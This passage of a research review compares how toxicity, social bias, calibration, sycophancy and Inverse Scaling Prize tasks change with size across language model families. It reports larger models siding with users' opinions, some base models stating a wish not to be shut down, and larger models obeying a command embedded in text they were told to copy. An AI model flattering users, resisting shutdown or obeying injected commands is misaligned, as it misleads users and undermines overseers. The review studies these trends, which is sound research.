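Jain and colleagues found a much less consistent relationship between toxicity and size in tuned models. In Llama 2-Chat, toxicity fell and then rose between 7B and 70B, while in Tulu 2, another tuned family, it rose and then fell. The differences were small in both families. Toxicity seems to rise with size in BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM tuned to follow instructions, where the average in widely used languages was 0.142 at 560M and 0.182 at 7.1B. But the 560M model's replies averaged only 96 characters, and the researchers suspected that its score was low because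 its replies were short and poor.

*ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023) took the broadest approach. It tested GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 at several sizes, and LLaMA at one, on six sets of prompts. Toxicity and disrespectful descriptions of people often increased with model size, "but not always", which is broadly consistent with the results above.

### Why scores from different papers cannot be compared

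It would be useful to put all these families on one graph. The differences in method make that impossible, even among studies that use the same kind of test:

| Family tested | Prompts | Continuations per prompt | Maximum length (tokens) | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1,000 | 25 | 20 | Open-source |
| Gopher | About 10,000 | 25 | 100 | Perspective API |
| NVIDIA's models | About 100,000 | 25 | 20 | Perspective API |
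| Pythia | 5,000, from a different set | 10 | 512 | Perspective API |

At around 1.3B or 1.4B parameters, the toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts was 51% for NVIDIA's model and 44% for the Gopher model. These figures don't show whether NVIDIA's training data was more toxic, because the continuations differed in length and the classifier may have differed too, even though both teams called it the Perspective API.

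Jigsaw retrains the API from time to time and doesn't always tell users. To measure how this affects published results, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences in February 2023, more than two years after the original scoring. The number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, even though the text was the same.

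They also rescored the continuations that 37 models had generated for HELM, which had been running for only about six months. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. text-curie-001, one of OpenAI's tuned models, moved the most, from 35th to 23rd, when its toxic fraction dropped from 10.7% to 9.0%. That 1.7-point drop is about as large as the difference between the smallest and largest GPT-3 models in HELM's original scores.

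Reusing old labels causes a subtler problem when researchers score their own continuations but keep the published scores for the prompts, as many do. About half of the "toxic" prompts are no longer toxic by the newer standard, so a model's replies to them look milder. When Pozzobon and colleagues also updated the prompt scores, the models' measured toxicity went back up, especially for toxic prompts.

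None of this much affects a trend within one paper, provided the team scored every size at about the same time. But comparing a small model's score from one paper with a large model's score from another can mislead. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring all the text for every new comparison, which is possible only if researchers publish the continuations as well as the scores.

### Social bias in Gopher

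Social bias is harder to compare across model sizes than toxicity because researchers don't agree on what to measure. Rae and colleagues ran several bias tests on Gopher, and the results depended heavily on small choices in how they measured bias.

One test gives the model an opening such as "The nurse was a" and compares the probabilities of female words (woman, girl, mother) and male words (man, boy, father) as the next word. The bias for an occupation is

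B = log [ Σ p(female words) / Σ p(male words) ]

A positive B means that the model associates the occupation with women, and a negative B means that it associates the occupation with men. Rae and colleagues averaged the absolute value of B over 76 occupations so that female and male stereotypes would not cancel out.

The average bias decreased slightly as the models grew when the opening used the word "was", but not when it used "is". Using only "male" and "female" instead of the full lists of gendered words also gave a much lower bias. Rae and colleagues concluded that bias had no consistent relation to model size. If they had tried only the wording with "was", they might have reported that larger models are less biased.

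Another test, Winogender, checks whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The technician told the customer he had completed the repair", the pronoun refers to the technician. An unbiased model should do equally well with "he", "she" and "they".

| Gopher, Winogender accuracy | 44M | 117M | 417M | 1.4B | 7.1B | 280B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pronouns | 0.533 | 0.593 | 0.549 | 0.558 | 0.593 | 0.714 |
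| Female pronouns | 0.517 | 0.596 | 0.554 | 0.554 | 0.571 | 0.713 |
| Male pronouns | 0.525 | 0.583 | 0.558 | 0.575 | 0.588 | 0.679 |

Overall accuracy rises unevenly up to 7.1B, where the model does no better than one with a sixtieth of its parameters. About two thirds of the improvement from 44M to 280B comes between 7.1B and 280B. Unfairness would appear as a gap in accuracy between female and male pronouns, but that gap is never more than about three points and changes direction several times across model sizes. Winogender has only 240 sentences for each kind of pronoun, so gaps of that size could easily be noise.

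Gopher models did worse on sentences that went against a stereotype than on sentences that fit one. This was true even of the largest model, despite its better overall accuracy.

Rae and colleagues also had the models continue sentences about people of different countries, occupations, races and religions, and scored how positive each continuation was. They measured bias as the average distance between the scores for one group and the scores for all groups together. Again they saw no strong relation between bias and model size.

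### Social bias in other families

The clearest rise appears in an experiment described in *Predictability and Surprise*, in which Anthropic's models predicted whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend. The researchers chose the task as an example of a harmful ability that might appear without warning, and said that language models should not be used for it. Each model saw 50 cases with their outcomes before making a prediction.

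"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" measured how often models wrongly predicted that defendants would reoffend, and divided the error rate for Black defendants by the rate for white defendants. A ratio of 1 would mean that the rates were equal. From about 12B parameters the ratio rose with size, and at 52B it reached 1.5 when the description left out the defendant's race and 2.21 when race was included. COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that journalists had already criticized for racial bias, had a ratio of 1.92.

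However, the ratio of overall accuracy for Black and white defendants, calculated from the same predictions, did not change clearly with model size. Both results can hold because it is mathematically impossible to satisfy every common definition of fairness at once. Racial bias therefore grew with size in these models under one definition, but not clearly under another.

BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark from 2022, reported that social bias typically grows with scale when the context is ambiguous. When the text doesn't settle the answer, a model has little to go on except its associations. Winogender sentences have a right answer, which may be one reason Gopher's results differ.

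Esiobu and colleagues ran the only study here that compares several model families on the same bias tests. They measured how often a model wrote something toxic or disrespectful about each of several hundred demographic groups, and compared this with the model's rate over all prompts. Their bias score is the percentage of groups for which they could not rule out a rate above this background rate. A higher score is meant to indicate more bias.

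| Family | Sizes | Overall bias score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M, 355M, 774M, 1.5B | 69.2, 66.3, 68.5, 67.3 |
| OPT | 1.3B, 30B, 175B | 79.5, 83.0, 83.3 |
| BLOOM | 559M, 1.1B, 1.7B, 3B, 7.1B | 65.2, 61.6, 62.3, 63.9, 64.2 |

Scores rise slightly with model size in OPT and show no trend in GPT-2. In BLOOM, they rise with each increase in size from 1.1B upwards, but the smallest model has the highest score of all, so the family as a whole shows no clear trend.

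The OPT result is weak evidence, partly because of how the score works. If a model treated every group identically, most groups would still fail the test, because the upper end of each group's margin of error would lie above the common rate. Such a model could therefore score close to 100%, so a rise in the score might mean either more bias or that the groups' rates had become more alike.

Another reason is that the researchers used different sampling settings. For GPT-2 and BLOOM, they used a fairly cautious one, which samples from the 40 most likely tokens and favours the likeliest among them. For OPT, they used one that allows more variety. LLaMA 7B's overall bias score was 66.7% with the cautious setting and 75.6% with the other. That difference of about nine points is more than twice the change between OPT's smallest and largest sizes. The setting may therefore explain much of why the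 OPT models scored higher than BLOOM.

Some of the individual tests are also very coarse. One covers only six groups, so its score moves in steps of 17 points. BLOOM scored 33% on it at 1.1B, 50% at 1.7B, 83% at 3B and 33% at 7.1B. A comparison of only two or three sizes could show a rise, a fall or no change, depending on which sizes were chosen.

### How many families showed a rise

The toxicity count compares other families of base models with the original trend, which is the rise in toxicity with model size in Anthropic's models. It separates measures of ordinary output from the worst-of-25 measure, on which Anthropic's trend was not smooth.

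| Toxicity after a prompt | Held | Absent | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity or toxic fraction | 4: Gopher (toxic prompts), GPT-3, LLaMA, Pythia | 1: NVIDIA's models | 0 |
| At least one toxic continuation in 25 | 0 | 2: Gopher, NVIDIA's models | 0 |

GPT-3 is the weakest of the four cases where the trend held. In Gopher and Pythia, the rise levelled off well before the largest model. Without a prompt, Gopher's average stayed flat and its toxicity probability fell as model size increased.

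The bias count relies on a looser comparison because no two teams used the same test. Wrongful predictions about Black defendants rose with size in Anthropic's models, and the count records whether other families also became more biased with size, on whatever test their researchers chose.

| Social bias | Held | Absent | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any test | 1: OPT | 3: Gopher, GPT-2, BLOOM | 0 |

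OPT's place in the table depends on accepting the bias score as valid. A reader who distrusts that score would also have to drop GPT-2 and BLOOM, leaving Gopher as the only other family, and Gopher shows no consistent trend.

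## Calibration and sycophancy: Anthropic's 2022 trends tested on other models

In 2022 Anthropic reported that its larger models were better at judging how likely their answers were to be right, but also agreed more often with whatever the user believed. Other teams have since found the calibration trend in several model families. The sycophancy trend reappeared in Google's PaLM but not in OpenAI's base models, and no one has fully explained the difference.

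### How Anthropic measured calibration

When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of those answers are correct. A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. For example, a model that has no information about a set of four-option questions and always gives each option 25% is perfectly calibrated.

There is some reason to expect good calibration from a base model. Suppose a certain token comes next with frequency q and the model gives it probability p. The average loss from predicting whether that token appears is

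−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p = q. Training therefore penalizes both overconfidence and underconfidence. But it does so for ordinary text, and exam questions may be another matter.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic base models with 800M, 3B, 12B and 52B parameters. Each had trained on 850 billion tokens, about twice as many as Anthropic's earlier research models had. The main test used all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench. The prompt listed the options with letters, and the researchers read off the probability the model assigned to each letter.

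They then took the model's most likely answer to each question, sorted these answers by probability into ten groups of equal size, and computed the expected calibration error:

ECE = (1/10) × Σ |average probability in the group − share correct in the group|

If a model assigns an average probability of 80% to a group of its answers and gets 65% of them right, the gap between confidence and accuracy for that group is 15 points.

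Calibration error fell with model size in almost all cases, and fell further when the prompt included five solved examples. Large models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA and on a logic test that was hard for them. Accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated across the BIG-bench tasks.

Calibration depended heavily on the question format. If the prompt doesn't list the options, the model may split its probability between different wordings of the correct answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". Replacing the last option with "none of the above" also made calibration much worse, even at 52B parameters.

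In a footnote to the same paper, Kadavath and colleagues report that performance on TruthfulQA did not decline as their models grew when the prompt included the answer options. The format may therefore explain part of the decline in Anthropic's earlier base models, although the newer models were also trained on more text.

The team also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. For each question they generated 30 answers and used the share that were right as the target. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. After training on trivia alone, the 52B model scored 0.151 on new trivia questions but 0.431 on a test of guessing a passage's last word, because it gave low probabilities throughout. Training on four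 kinds of task, including that one, lowered the second score to 0.108. Larger models were generally better calibrated when predicting their own correctness too, but even a large model could be badly calibrated on a kind of question it had not trained on.

### Calibration in other families

The BIG-bench collaboration had already found that calibration improves with size across a wide range of models, as Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged. They also credited Rae and colleagues, who had briefly tested Gopher's calibration on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. The promising results led Kadavath and colleagues to try several formats.

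*LitCab* (2023) compared sizes within LLaMA (7B, 13B and 30B) and Llama 2 (7B and 13B). In both families, the largest model tested was better calibrated than the smaller ones on short answers, but LLaMA-30B was not better calibrated than the smaller LLaMA models on longer answers. The paper also found that GPT-2 1.5B had a consistently lower calibration error than LLaMA-30B, despite being less accurate. So calibration levels, like toxicity levels, differ between families.

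When models write freely, the effect of model size on calibration depends heavily on the kind of text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) studied whether a model's uncertainty about its own text matches how well it predicts human text. It fitted a power law relating calibration error to model size in base models from Qwen2.5 (seven sizes), Llama 3 (four), Llama 2 (three) and Pythia (five). The exponents were close to the theoretical values of −0.33 for programming problems, −0.10 for stories and 0.089 for Wikipedia passages. At those values, a tenfold larger model has about 47% of the error on programming problems and 79% on stories, while its error on Wikipedia passages is slightly higher.

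These results all concern base models. Tuning often makes calibration worse, so a sweep that mixes base and tuned models could easily miss the trend. Kadavath and colleagues found that Anthropic's models looked very badly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers tune a model towards answers that people prefer. Flattening the model's probabilities by a fixed amount easily corrected most of this miscalibration. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested tuned models with 7B or 8B parameters and found that they typically gave their own answers a probability of 0.89 or more, well above their accuracy.

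### The sycophancy test

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported the sycophancy trend in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). The test questions have no agreed answers and cover politics, philosophy and research on natural language processing (the field that produces language models).

In each prompt, a user gives a short biography that reveals their views, then asks the assistant to choose between two options. The prompt ends with the opening words of the assistant's reply, so the model only has to supply the choice. The score is the percentage of questions on which the model assigns a higher probability to the option that matches the user's view. A model unaffected by the biography would score about 50%.

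Models' agreement with users rose steeply with size, up to 52B parameters. On the political questions, the largest base model sided with the user about 75% of the time. Perez and colleagues also compared models after different amounts of RLHF, including none, and found similar sycophancy throughout. The trend was already present before any RLHF, so it can't be explained by human raters rewarding flattery, which many people had assumed was the cause. Perez and colleagues called the trend "worrying yet perhaps expected", since people in online discussions often talk to others who share their views.

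### The same questions on OpenAI's models

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist found the result hard to believe because nothing in the prompt indicates that the assistant shares the user's opinions, so a well-calibrated predictor should not be confident that they agree. One reader replied that this confidence might be correct for the text the model was trained on. The objection therefore doesn't refute the finding, but it is a reason to check other base models.

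Soon after the paper appeared, nostalgebraist ran 200 to 400 of the questions on each model through OpenAI's paid service. A more careful run in 2023 included base models that OpenAI had just released. The scores below are for the NLP questions.

| OpenAI model | Type | First run (%) | 2023 run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| curie | Base | 48 | |
| davinci | Base | 49 | 53.7 |
| code-davinci-002 | Base | 57 | |
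| davinci-002 | Base | | 53.5 |
| text-davinci-001 | Tuned | 60 | |
| text-davinci-002 | Tuned | 95 | |
| text-davinci-003 | Tuned | 93 | |

Base models of every size agreed with the user about 50% of the time. In the first run, GPT-3's curie and davinci scored almost the same despite their very different sizes. An OpenAI researcher later reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4 on 1,000 questions. The standard error is about 1.6 points, so that model probably does favor the user's view, but only slightly.

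The two most sycophantic models were both tuned, so the test can detect sycophancy. Text-davinci-001 was also tuned but did not score high, so tuning alone doesn't guarantee a high score. Neither model size nor the type of tuning explained the difference, and nostalgebraist suggested that OpenAI might have used different human-feedback data.

### Three proposed explanations

Readers of the 2023 results suggested several reasons for the disagreement. One of the Anthropic paper's authors suggested the difference in scoring, but when nostalgebraist also computed Anthropic's measure, the results were very similar to the original ones. Perez and colleagues had counted the questions on which the sycophantic option was the more probable one, while nostalgebraist had averaged the probability of that option. A model that gives the sycophantic option 55% on every question scores 100% by the count and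 55% by the average, so a weak but consistent lean in OpenAI's models would have scored much higher by the count.

Another reader noticed that Anthropic's prompt had the assistant begin with "I believe the best answer is", whereas nostalgebraist's went straight to the opening bracket of the answer. Adding the missing words raised davinci from 53.7% to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002 from 53.5% to 52.6%. The changes were small and went in different directions, even among models of the same size.

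The remaining suggestion was that Anthropic's "zero-step" model might not have been a true base model. In earlier work, Anthropic had started RLHF from models already tuned with context distillation, which imitates the effect of a prompt full of polite, helpful conversations. If Perez and colleagues had done the same, the trend would be much less surprising, because larger models might be better at imitating an agreeable assistant. Perez replied that the paper used no context distillation at any point. The paper also describes the zero-step models as pretrained language models.

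Agreement rose with size in Anthropic's base models but not in OpenAI's. The scoring and the wording don't explain this difference, and Perez's answer rules out distillation. The two companies' training data may well be responsible, but these tests can't show that.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured how much more often models abandoned a moral verdict after a user disagreed than after a neutral remark. In one open model, OLMo-3 7B, this difference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps when the developers added instruction data late in pretraining, yet the resulting model still counts as a base model. In Apertus 8B, the difference stayed low until tuning, although its pretraining data also included instruction-style text. Knowing that a model has had no separate tuning is therefore not enough to tell how much it will behave like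 an assistant.

### PaLM shows the rise

PaLM is the best evidence that the trend was not peculiar to Anthropic. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested PaLM on 1,000 questions from each of Perez's three sets, using the same style of prompt. Sycophancy increased by 19.8% from the 8B base model to the 62B one, and by 10.0% from 62B to 540B.

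The researchers also removed the biographies, and the models then showed no strong preference for the options that would have matched the user. Without this control, larger models might have appeared more sycophantic just because their default answers happened to match the invented users' views.

The researchers saw no obvious reason for the trend, but suggested that larger models might be better at working out which option fits the user's opinion. That is plausible, since a model has to identify a user's view to side with it. But this ability can't fully explain the trend, because GPT-4's base model can surely match a biography to one of two options, and it scored only 56.7%. A model must also have learned to predict that the assistant will agree with the user.

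Among the smaller models, tuning increased sycophancy more than size did. Google's instruction-tuned version of PaLM-8B repeated the user's opinion 26.0% more often than the base version, while moving from 8B to 62B parameters produced a smaller increase. Wei, Huang and colleagues then trained the tuned models for another 1,000 steps on artificial examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on whether a claim was true. This reduced agreement with the user by between 4.7% and 10.0%, depending on the model.

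### Open-weight base models in 2026

Researchers can now run the Perez questions on models whose weights anyone can download. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, did this at each stage of training for three models:

| Agreement with the user (%) | Base | After instruction tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 93.5 |
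| Tülu 3 8B (base: Llama 3.1) | 72.1 | 84.8 | 93.5 |

The three base scores are close, even though different organizations trained the models. All three are well above the score of davinci, a far larger model. Base models from outside Anthropic and Google can therefore be sycophantic, even if they aren't huge. But the study covers only one size per family, so it can't show whether sycophancy increases with size.

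The comparison with OpenAI's models is only approximate. Yang and colleagues had each model write a reply, used another model to judge whose side the reply took, and discarded replies with no clear stance. Base models write more malformed replies than tuned ones, so the filtering could affect the base-model results most, and those are the results of interest here.

Other recent studies use factual questions, on which the user suggests a wrong answer. The usual score is the flip rate, the share of correct answers that a model gives up. Yao and colleagues pointed out that this mixes two things, which they separated as follows:

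gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the suggestion is strong enough to close the initial gap in confidence between that answer and the model's original one. A larger model could therefore switch less often just because it was more confident in its original answer, even if it is just as easy to influence.

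All the base models moved towards an answer that someone in the prompt had endorsed, and a professor's endorsement moved them more than that of a stranger described as unreliable. Much of this shift was simple repetition of an option in the prompt, since mentioning an option without endorsing it produced between half and all of the professor's effect. When the user objected after the model had answered, the base models largely kept their answers, but the tuned models often gave theirs up.

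Yao and colleagues argued that earlier studies disagreed partly because they had measured two different behaviours, deferring to a claim in the prompt and giving way in conversation. This explanation is convincing for much of the literature, but it doesn't explain why results for Anthropic's and OpenAI's base models conflicted, since nostalgebraist used Perez's own questions and put the user's view in the prompt in the same way.

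*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on size. The study covers 56 checkpoints from six open-weight families, from 0.3B to 32B parameters, and 13 kinds of added text, such as expert opinions, bribes and statements of the user's belief. The flip rate had no significant correlation with size in base models, but it fell clearly as size increased in instruction-tuned models.

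The flip rate for base models stayed roughly flat as size increased, while two underlying measures changed in opposing ways. From the smallest to the largest base model in a family, the typical gap in favour of the truth grew by 2.88 logits (units of log-odds), but pressure also shifted the typical item 0.85 logits further away from the truth. After the pressure, the larger model still favoured the truth more strongly than the smaller one in 81% of comparisons. This advantage seldom changed which answer the model ranked first, so it had little effect on the flip rate.

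Studies in which users challenge a model's answers also disagree about the effect of size. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) reports that sycophancy increased with size in Qwen and did not decrease in Llama 2. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports that larger models held their positions longer, and *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that sycophancy on factual questions fell with size. None of these results contradicts the trend that Perez and colleagues reported, because their questions were about opinions, which have no right answer, whereas greater knowledge helps a model resist the user on factual questions.

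### Self-preservation

Anthropic's 2022 paper also reported that larger models more often expressed a desire not to be shut down. In the base models, the increase was hardly steady. The smaller models clustered around 50%, the level expected from guessing, and only the 22B and 52B models stood out, at roughly 60%. Because the increase appeared in only two models from one family, it is a weak basis for a forecast.

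Neither nostalgebraist's runs nor the PaLM study repeated this test. The later sycophancy studies above didn't cover it either, so there are no results for it from a second model family.

### How many families showed each trend

The count compares base models from other families with Anthropic's. The calibration row covers multiple-choice questions and short answers. The models in the BIG-bench study count as one entry there. The sycophancy row covers only Perez's opinion questions.

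| Trend in Anthropic's base models | Held | Absent | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration improves with size | 3: BIG-bench's models, LLaMA, Llama 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement with the user's opinion rises with size | 1: PaLM | 2: GPT-3, OpenAI's newer pair (babbage-002 and davinci-002) | 0 |
| Desire to avoid shutdown rises with size | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The verdicts for Llama 2 and OpenAI's newer pair are the least secure because each covers only two model sizes. The pooled result for six open-weight families on factual questions would add another "absent" to the sycophancy row, but it comes from a different test and doesn't separate the families.

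## The Inverse Scaling Prize: tasks found on GPT-3 and tested on held-out families

Most of the comparisons so far exist because separate teams happened to run similar tests on different models. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which McKenzie and colleagues ran from June to October 2022, compared model families by design. Entrants used GPT-3 to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and the organizers then repeated the tests on families that entrants could not use.

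### How the contest worked

Each entrant submitted a set of test items, an argument for why the task mattered, and a plot of GPT-3's scores at four sizes from 350M to 175B parameters. In ten of the eleven winning tasks, the model chooses between two answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The model passes an item if it gives the right answer the higher probability. The contest instead measured the loss on the right answer, which can keep rising after accuracy has reached zero.

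The held-out families were Anthropic's research models and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. McKenzie and colleagues included them in case entrants had fitted a task, deliberately or not, to the quirks of one family. Even a third prize required inverse scaling in some public models and some of these private models, and the $100,000 grand prize required it in all of them.

The organizers also had people answer at least 50 items from each winning task. This was a sensible precaution, because a task with its right and wrong labels swapped would almost certainly show inverse scaling. People's answers matched the labels at least 98% of the time on every task.

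The contest attracted 99 submissions over two rounds. Eleven won third prizes, and none won anything higher.

The private families were only partly hidden from entrants. First-round entrants received their results on those models and could submit an improved version in the second round. Two of the winning tasks, Resisting Correction and Redefine, were updated this way. OPT was never hidden, because the organizers gave entrants software for testing OPT models up to 13B.

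### Eleven tasks in five other families

The table compares the largest model in each family with the smallest, so "held" means the largest did clearly worse. "U" marks U-shaped scaling, in which performance first falls with size and then rises. "Unclear" means McKenzie and colleagues' written results do not show how the two models compare. The PaLM verdicts are based on scores from Wei and colleagues' *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*.

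| Task | What the model has to do | Anthropic | Gopher | Chinchilla | OPT | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its mistake | Held | Held (U) | Reversed (U) | Held (U) | Held (U) |
| Memo Trap | End a famous phrase with a different word | Held | Held | Held | Held (U) | Held (U) |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol or word | Held | Held | Held | Held | Held |
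| Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence without obeying the command in it | Held | Held | Held | Held | Held (U) |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid argument: if P then Q; not Q; so not P | Held | Held | Held | Held | Held (U) |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Held | Held | Held | Held | Held |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that adds new information | Unclear | Held | Held | Unclear | Held |
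| NeQA | Answer a question that contains "not" | Held | Held | Unclear | Unclear | Absent (U) |
| Sig Figs | Round to a number of significant figures | Held | Held | Absent | Absent | Reversed (U) |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds and not by its outcome | Held | Held | Held | Unclear (U) | Reversed (U) |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after examples that repeat one answer | Held | Held | Unclear | Absent or reversed | Reversed |

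On this reading, the trend held on all eleven tasks in Gopher, ten in Anthropic's models, seven each in Chinchilla and PaLM, and six in OPT.

Some of these verdicts rest on weaker evidence than they appear to. The right answer to every Modus Tollens item is "Yes", so a slight lean towards "No" can drop a model's accuracy from 100% to 0%. Outside PaLM, small models scored near 100% and large ones near 0%. This change is consistent, but it might reflect a shift in the models' default answer more than in their logic. On Pattern Match Suppression, models had little accuracy to lose. PaLM fell from 4.8% to 0.1%, and GPT-3's smallest model already scored zero, so any decline in GPT-3 must have been in the probabilities.

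On Prompt Injection, most families' performance improved and then got worse, and the table counts the later decline. Models got better at copying the sentence up to about 10²¹ arithmetic operations of training compute. Beyond that, they got better at following commands, including the one they were supposed to ignore. Someone who tested only small models would have predicted steady improvement.

### Memo Trap held almost everywhere

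In one Memo Trap prompt, the model must complete a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy". It passes if it gives "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder". Larger models have memorized more of their training text, so they tend to give the usual ending a higher probability. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, whom McKenzie and colleagues cite, had found that models memorized roughly 19% more of the training data with a tenfold increase in size.

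In most families, accuracy fell with every increase in size. OPT and PaLM recovered a little at their largest sizes, but both started above 50% and finished below it. Michaelov and Bergen (2023) found in *Emergent Inabilities?* that performance on the task also worsened during training in one Pythia model.

McKenzie and colleagues took the agreement as a sign that the effect does not depend on the particular training text or on common variations in training. This seems right, probably because any large collection of web text contains famous phrases many times over, so the differences between the families' data probably don't matter here. However, a few of the errors may not be real, because a model that favors "fonder" might have gone on to add a new ending after it.

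### Repetitive Algebra and Sig Figs split the families

A Repetitive Algebra prompt contains nine solved equations with the answer 39, then one with the answer 35, and finally an unsolved equation whose answer is 39. A model gets it right if it does the algebra or copies the most common answer, but wrong if it copies the most recent answer.

Accuracy fell with size in GPT-3, Anthropic's models and Gopher. In OPT it mostly improved or followed a U shape, and in PaLM it rose at every step, from 22.0% at 1B to 90.6% at 540B. PaLM's smallest model was already far below 50%, so it seems to have already had the tendency that the other families developed with size. McKenzie and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that training data might explain the difference between families, since some texts reward copying recent items, or skill at arithmetic, more than others do.

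In Sig Figs, the model must round a number to, for example, two significant figures. The wrong option rounds it to two decimal places, a more familiar operation. GPT-3, Anthropic's models and Gopher scored near 50% at small sizes and fell well below that as they grew. OPT and Chinchilla stayed near 50% even at large sizes. PaLM's score declined up to the 62B model, then recovered to 59.9%.

Two of these contrasts narrow down the possible causes. OPT comes in the same sizes as GPT-3, so parameter count can't explain why only GPT-3 declined. Gopher and Chinchilla had nearly the same mix of training text, so data sources probably don't explain the difference between them. The amount of training is a more likely explanation, since Chinchilla's largest model trained on far more text than Gopher's.

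### Why the winners' success rate is too high

The judges had the results for Anthropic's models, Gopher and Chinchilla when they chose the winners, so many tasks whose trends did not reappear in those families were left out of the tables. These counts therefore don't measure the chance that a trend found in GPT-3 will reappear in another family.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a GPT-3 trend has a 50% chance of appearing in each new family, independently of the others. Of 99 such trends, about 12 would appear in all three private families by luck:

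99 × ½ × ½ × ½ ≈ 12

A table of those 12 would show perfect agreement, even though the true rate was one half.

Estimating the real rate would require the number of submissions that showed inverse scaling in GPT-3 but not in the private models, which McKenzie and colleagues do not report. The number of losing entries is a poor substitute, because a task could also lose for being unimportant, unoriginal or too narrow, or for showing an uneven trend in GPT-3 itself.

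In *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the post announcing the final winners, the organizers' first suggestion for why nobody had earned a larger prize was that robust inverse scaling is "rare and idiosyncratic". They had written in the call for entries, *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize*, that great difficulty in finding examples would be some evidence that scale would not make models noticeably worse in the near term.

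In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) searched less selectively for inverse scaling, though in a different kind of model. They tested 19 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, from four families. They divided eight standard benchmarks into subtasks and compared every pair of models within a family. They recorded a case of inverse scaling if the subtask had at least 20 questions and the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly than the larger one.

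Inverse scaling appeared in at least one model family on 115 subtasks. It appeared in only one family on 73 of these, in two on 29, and in three or more on 13. So 37% of the subtasks that showed inverse scaling in one family also showed it in another.

That figure can't be applied to GPT-3. The benchmarks test visual and academic skills, two of the families have only two or three models, and only about a third of the individual cases passed even a lenient significance test. Still, the figure differs greatly from the eleven out of eleven in Gopher.

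### PaLM tests a new family and a larger scale at once

PaLM was not used to choose the winners, so it is the fairest test in the table. Wei and colleagues used the contest's prompts and scoring. The scores below are percentages, except on Prompt Injection, where they are losses and lower is better.

| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Wei and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
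| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
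| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Improving |

They counted four tasks that still showed inverse scaling, six with U-shaped scaling and one on which performance improved throughout. They concluded that an inverse trend may not continue in larger models.

McKenzie and colleagues replied that on three of the six U-shaped tasks (Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA) the largest PaLM model still scored below the smallest. The table shows the same for Modus Tollens, which both teams acknowledged. The NeQA gap is only 3.7 points on 300 questions and could easily be noise. The largest model clearly scored above the smallest on only two of the six tasks, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect.

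The two teams agree about the numbers but are answering different questions. The last step is most useful for guessing how a model larger than 540B would do, while comparing the smallest and largest models is more useful for judging whether scale has made up for the earlier decline. The labels also involve some judgement, since Prompt Injection still counts as inverse even though its loss improved from 2.2 to 1.7 in the last step.

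When a trend reverses in PaLM, the cause could be the different model family or the larger scale. PaLM has its own data and tokenizer, and its largest model has about twice as many parameters as any model in the contest and used about five times as much training compute.

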